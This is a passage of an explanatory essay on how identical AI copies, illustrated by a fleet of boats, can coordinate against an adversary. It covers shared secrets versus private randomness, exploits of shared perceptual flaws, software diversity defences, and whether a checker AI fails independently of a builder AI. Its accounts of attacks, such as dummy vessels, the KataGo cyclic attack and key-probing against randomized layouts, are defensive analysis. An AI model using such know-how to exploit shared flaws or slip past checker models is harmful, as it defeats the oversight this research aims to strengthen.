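If the policy always picks the same site, the adversary waits there and the copies never win. They can do better with private random draws. If each copy picks independently and evenly among n sites, they win with probability (n − 1)/n²:

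| Sites in the mix | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2/9 |
| 4 | 3/16 |

Adding a third or fourth site makes the ambush easier to avoid, but the copies miss each other more often.

No private scheme beats 1/4, even if the two copies use different odds. Let them choose site k with probabilities pₖ and qₖ, and let xₖ = √(pₖqₖ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the four values of xₖ add up to at most 1. The adversary ambushes the site with the largest value, x₁, so the chance of winning is

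x₂² + x₃² + x₄² ≤ x₁(x₂ + x₃ + x₄) ≤ x₁(1 − x₁) ≤ 1/4

If both copies hold the same secret random number, they can use it to pick the same site, with each of the four equally likely. They then always meet, and the adversary guesses the site a quarter of the time, so they win with probability 3/4. Private draws would also hide each copy's choice from the adversary, but they would hide it from the other copy too.

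The gap between private draws and a shared secret widens as the group grows. If ten copies must all meet, they succeed at most 1 time in 1,024 with private draws, but still three times in four with a shared secret.

### Teams that can't correlate their choices

In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, von Stengel and Koller (1997) introduced the *team-maxmin equilibrium* for teams in this position. It is the set of independent random strategies that guarantees a team with one common payoff the most it can get against a well-informed adversary. In the four-site game, it is an even mix over two sites, with a value of 1/4. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), the value of a team-maxmin equilibrium is unique, and no other equilibrium of the game is better for the team.

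Some equilibria are much worse. Suppose both copies always go to the first site and the adversary waits there. This plan always fails, but it is a Nash equilibrium because a copy that moved alone would miss its partner and gain nothing. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) proved in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that the worst Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the team-maxmin equilibrium.

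Basilico and colleagues also defined the *price of uncorrelation*, the team's value with correlated strategies divided by its value with independent ones. Here it is 3/4 divided by 1/4, or 3. They proved that it never exceeds mⁿ⁻², where m is the number of actions each player has and n is the number of players, including the adversary. With four sites, the limit is 4 for two copies and 262,144 for ten.

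The value also depends on when the team can communicate. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, compared teams that can communicate throughout a game, only before it, or never. More communication can't lower the team's value. In the four-site game, copies that never correlate their choices win 1/4 of the time, and copies that agree on a secret beforehand win 3/4. If a scout could see the ambush and radio its location, the copies would always win. The loss from lacking communication can be very large in games built to show it, but Celli and Gatti found that teams in randomly generated games lost very little when they couldn't communicate during play. The four-site game is a hard case because the copies get nothing unless they meet.

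Jammed boats can still coordinate before they leave. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) describes how a team can jointly draw one complete plan before a game starts, with each member then carrying out its part. The boats could load such a plan, or a list of random numbers, in harbour. With a list, they would also have to agree on which number to use. If each boat took the next number whenever it made a decision, a boat delayed by fog would end up using different numbers from the others, so assigning the numbers to dates is safer.

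Private random draws can be enough when a failed attempt does little harm. In *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) describe two robots at a narrow guarded door. In each round, each robot crosses or hides, and the guard scans one of them. The team wins if exactly one robot crosses while the guard scans the other. If the guard catches a robot, the team can try again, but if both robots cross at once, both break.

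With shared random numbers, the robots can choose one of them to cross in each round, and they succeed after two rounds on average. Without shared numbers, each robot can cross with a small probability ε in each round. A round then ends in success with probability ε(1 − ε) and in a breakage with probability ε², so the team eventually succeeds with probability 1 − ε. A smaller ε makes success more likely but the game longer, since it lasts 1/ε rounds on average. A 99 percent chance of success takes about a hundred rounds, but boats that must gather before morning may have time for only one.

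### The secret as a common weakness

An adversary who captures one copy also gets any secret that all the copies hold. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) explains why a random number doesn't help a team once the adversary can see it. The team would do at least as well by always playing as if it had drawn the value that works best for it. In the four-site game, a team that keeps using a captured secret never wins.

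Let c be the chance that the adversary has the secret. Copies that rely entirely on the secret win with probability ¾(1 − c). They can hedge by using the secret to pick two of the four sites and then choosing between those two privately. The hedge wins 3/8 of the time if the secret is safe and 1/4 if it isn't, so it is better than complete reliance once c exceeds 60 percent. A large fleet can easily pass that threshold. If each of a hundred boats has an independent 1 percent chance of capture, the adversary gets a fleet-wide secret 63 percent of the time.

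Giving different secrets to different members limits the damage if one is captured, but it weakens coordination. Brice and colleagues study three teammates who each call heads or tails and win only if all three match the adversary's call. They win 12.5% of the time if each draws privately and 50% of the time if all three share one secret. If each pair shares its own secret number between 0 and 1, they can win at most about 27.8% of the time.

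In that best strategy, each player calls heads if both of the numbers it holds are at least α, and tails otherwise. All three call heads when all three numbers are at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. All three call tails when at least two numbers are below α, which has probability 3α² − 2α³. These probabilities are equal when α is about 0.347. An adversary who captures one player learns two of the numbers, but the other two players still share the third in secret.

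Random plans also don't fix a shared perceptual flaw. Suppose the copies avoid any site that looks blocked, and the opponent has dummy vessels that fool them both. With one dummy, the copies choose among three sites and win 2/3 of the time, and with two dummies they win half the time. With three, both copies go to the only site that still looks open, where the opponent is waiting, so they lose even though their secret hasn't leaked.

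### Different roles and sensors

Giving copies different roles changes their contexts but not their policy, so copies that know one another's roles can still predict one another. Roles helped in the markets Begin and colleagues ran, but similar variations did little in other tests, so the benefit of roles is uncertain.

Sensors can protect perception directly, but how the owner distributes them matters. Suppose a dummy vessel fools cameras but not sonar. If fifty boats have only cameras and fifty have only sonar, the dummy fools half the fleet and the two halves disagree about what is there, which is worse than fooling every boat.

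Putting both sensors on every boat is usually better. If a dummy fools the camera half the time and the sonar a fifth of the time, independently, it fools both only a tenth of the time. The boats still have the same equipment and policy, so they can predict one another as well as before, apart from differences in what each has observed. They need a rule for when the sensors disagree. If they treat an inlet as open whenever either sensor shows it open, this dummy will fool them less often, but they will more often head for an inlet that really is blocked.

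### Software that differs on the inside

Computer security has tested diversity among copies more thoroughly than any other field. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, proposed randomizing features of a program that don't affect its specified behaviour. They tested the idea on a simple buffer overflow, an attack that sends a program more data than it has reserved space for. The surplus overwrites neighbouring memory and can make the program run the attacker's instructions, but only if the attacker knows where things are in memory. They disrupted the attack by randomizing the amount of memory set aside for each running function.

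Operating systems later adopted a broader version that loads the parts of a program at random memory addresses. Franz's *E unibus pluram* went further and proposed an app store whose compiler would generate a unique but functionally identical version of a program for every download.

Randomizing the memory addresses in each copy of a program has almost no effect on coordination. The program's specification fixes the output for each valid input but not the memory addresses, so two randomized versions behave identically in normal use and each can predict the other exactly. They differ only when an input makes the program break its own rules, as an overflow does.

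Attackers have still found ways to defeat randomized layouts, even over a network. Evans (2006) explains in the talk *N-Variant Systems* that these defences depend on a secret key. Attackers can recover the key by incremental probing, with an insider's help, or through side channels such as the time a program takes to respond. Guessing a four-byte key all at once means searching more than four billion possibilities. But if the program's responses let the attacker check one byte at a time, and the key stays the same between attempts, finding it takes at most 4 × 256, or 1,024, guesses.

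When the defence works, a wrong guess often crashes the program. The owner of an office server can restart it, but a boat whose software crashes at sea may never reach the inlet.

Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006) describe a defence that needs no secret. Their system runs several variants of a program on the same input and checks for differences in behaviour. The designers build the variants so that no single input can exploit all of them. For example, one variant might use only low memory addresses and another only high ones. An attack that depends on a fixed address can then succeed in at most one variant, and the system detects the attack when the other fails.

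Each boat can run all the variants, so jamming doesn't separate them and the boats remain identical to one another. The main drawback is that this takes more computing power, because the system does the same work at least twice. The 2014 article *Security through Diversity* suggests that this matters a great deal in practice. It reports that companies typically adopt only techniques that don't slow their systems, and that a tenfold slowdown would rule a technique out.

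### Whether neural networks allow the same trick

Developers can rearrange a neural network without changing its outputs by swapping hidden units, which do the network's intermediate calculations, along with all their connections. Rearranging the network this way might stop an attacker who tampers with particular weights in a computer's memory.

It would not stop a dummy vessel or the cyclic attack on KataGo, because those exploits are valid inputs that the policy itself turns into bad actions. Two networks that give the same output for every input are therefore vulnerable to the same exploits.

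A useful change would alter the policy's actions only in exploitable contexts. A software specification separates valid behaviour from errors, but nobody has a complete specification of what a real vessel looks like. Developers therefore have to train networks that differ more broadly, and these will also disagree in some harmless cases.

Such disagreements make the N-variant method harder to apply. If two networks on a boat disagree on 2 percent of ordinary scenes and the boat makes a thousand decisions a day, it gets twenty false alarms a day. The boat can't stop for each one, so it needs a rule for choosing between the networks, and an adversary can then attack that rule.

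### What retraining can and can't separate

The closest theory is in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, where Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate classifiers that rarely all fail on the same input. Their theorems are about classifiers that choose between two answers.

Training involves random choices, and an unlucky set of them can make one classifier err where another trained on the same data would be right. Retraining with new random numbers helps with such errors. But if the data lack the examples needed to get an input right, every classifier trained on them will probably get it wrong.

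Suppose one coastal scene in a thousand shows an unlit barge. A random sample of 1,000 scenes has a 37 percent chance of containing none, and a model retrained on such a sample can't learn about unlit barges from it. Reducing that chance below 1 percent takes about 4,600 scenes. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a shared failure to γ requires multiplying the data by a factor proportional to log(1/γ).

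Training each classifier on a separate dataset is the surest remedy for correlated failure. If each training run has a probability q of producing a classifier that errs on a particular input, k classifiers trained this way all err on that input with probability qᵏ. With five classifiers and a q of 10 percent, that probability is 1 in 100,000.

Repeated training on one dataset gives a weaker guarantee, and only if the training method is stable. Suppose replacing the dataset while keeping the same random numbers changes the answer with probability at most d. Then, for at least a fraction 1 − √d of datasets, the probability that all k classifiers err is at most (2q + √d)ᵏ. If d is 1 percent, this limit is 0.24 percent for the same five classifiers. Such stability requires so much data that using separate datasets takes less data in total, unless the group is extremely large.

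A developer with a fixed amount of data can divide it among the copies, which makes each copy less accurate. Cohen and colleagues show that two classifiers trained on half the data each can fail together less often than a single classifier trained on all of it fails. Dividing the data helps when one correct answer is enough, as when a person applies to several banks for a loan. It is less useful to a fleet that needs sixty boats to be right. The theory also doesn't yet cover models that share pretrained components, as many language models do.

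### Measuring independence

Models that look different may still fail together, so their owner has to measure how independent they are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a measure for cases where one AI writes software and another checks it. The measure is the share of the builder's flaws that the checker misses, divided by the share it misses of flaws from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the checker misses 25 percent of the builder's flaws but only 10 percent of the others, the ratio is 2.5.

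Ghanem argues that using a different vendor is weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same earlier models. The owner should therefore measure the ratio again whenever either model changes. Tools that apply fixed rules can provide more independence for the faults they cover. Ghanem has not yet tested the proposal in an experiment.

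Existing experiments suggest that programs can look different and still share the same mistakes. Ron and colleagues tested AI-written programs and found 146 pairs in which the two programs were in different programming languages and each had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues found 16 different patterns of failure among 34 faulty solutions to one problem, but most came from the same underlying mistake.

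Choosing models for their differences helps. Of the pairs Nogueira and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the least correlated. In votes among five programs, this pair achieved 69 percent of the improvement possible with independent failures, compared with an average of 44 percent. But the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, solved 97 percent of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98 percent. An owner who replaces some copies of the best model may lose accuracy. The owner must also pay for a second system, an expense Schneier objected to in mixed computer networks.

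The effect on coordination depends on the group's task. Suppose two boats each judge whether the same inlet is open, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. The middle column uses the correlation of 0.40 that Begin and colleagues measured between different models.

| Outcome | Errors always shared | Correlation of 0.40 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boats agree | 100% | 89% | 82% |
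| Both are right | 90% | 85% | 81% |
| At least one is right | 90% | 95% | 99% |

Different models are better if one correct boat is enough, and worse if the boats must agree or both must be right.

### Shared conventions over different internals

The table is based on the assumption that boats that judge the inlet alike also act alike. Boats running different models may not, since an option that stands out to one model may not stand out to another. An explicit convention can make them act alike. The rule "Go to the first inlet on the chart that looks open" gives the same answer for any two models that see the same inlets as open, however differently they work inside. "Go to the nearest open inlet" doesn't, because the boats are in different places.

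An adversary who knows the convention also knows where to wait, so the boats should combine it with a shared secret. They could use the secret to generate the same random ranking of the four inlets, and each could go to the highest-ranked inlet that looks open to it. If all four inlets are open but one boat mistakes one of them for blocked, the two boats still meet three times in four, because the mistake matters only when that inlet ranks first.
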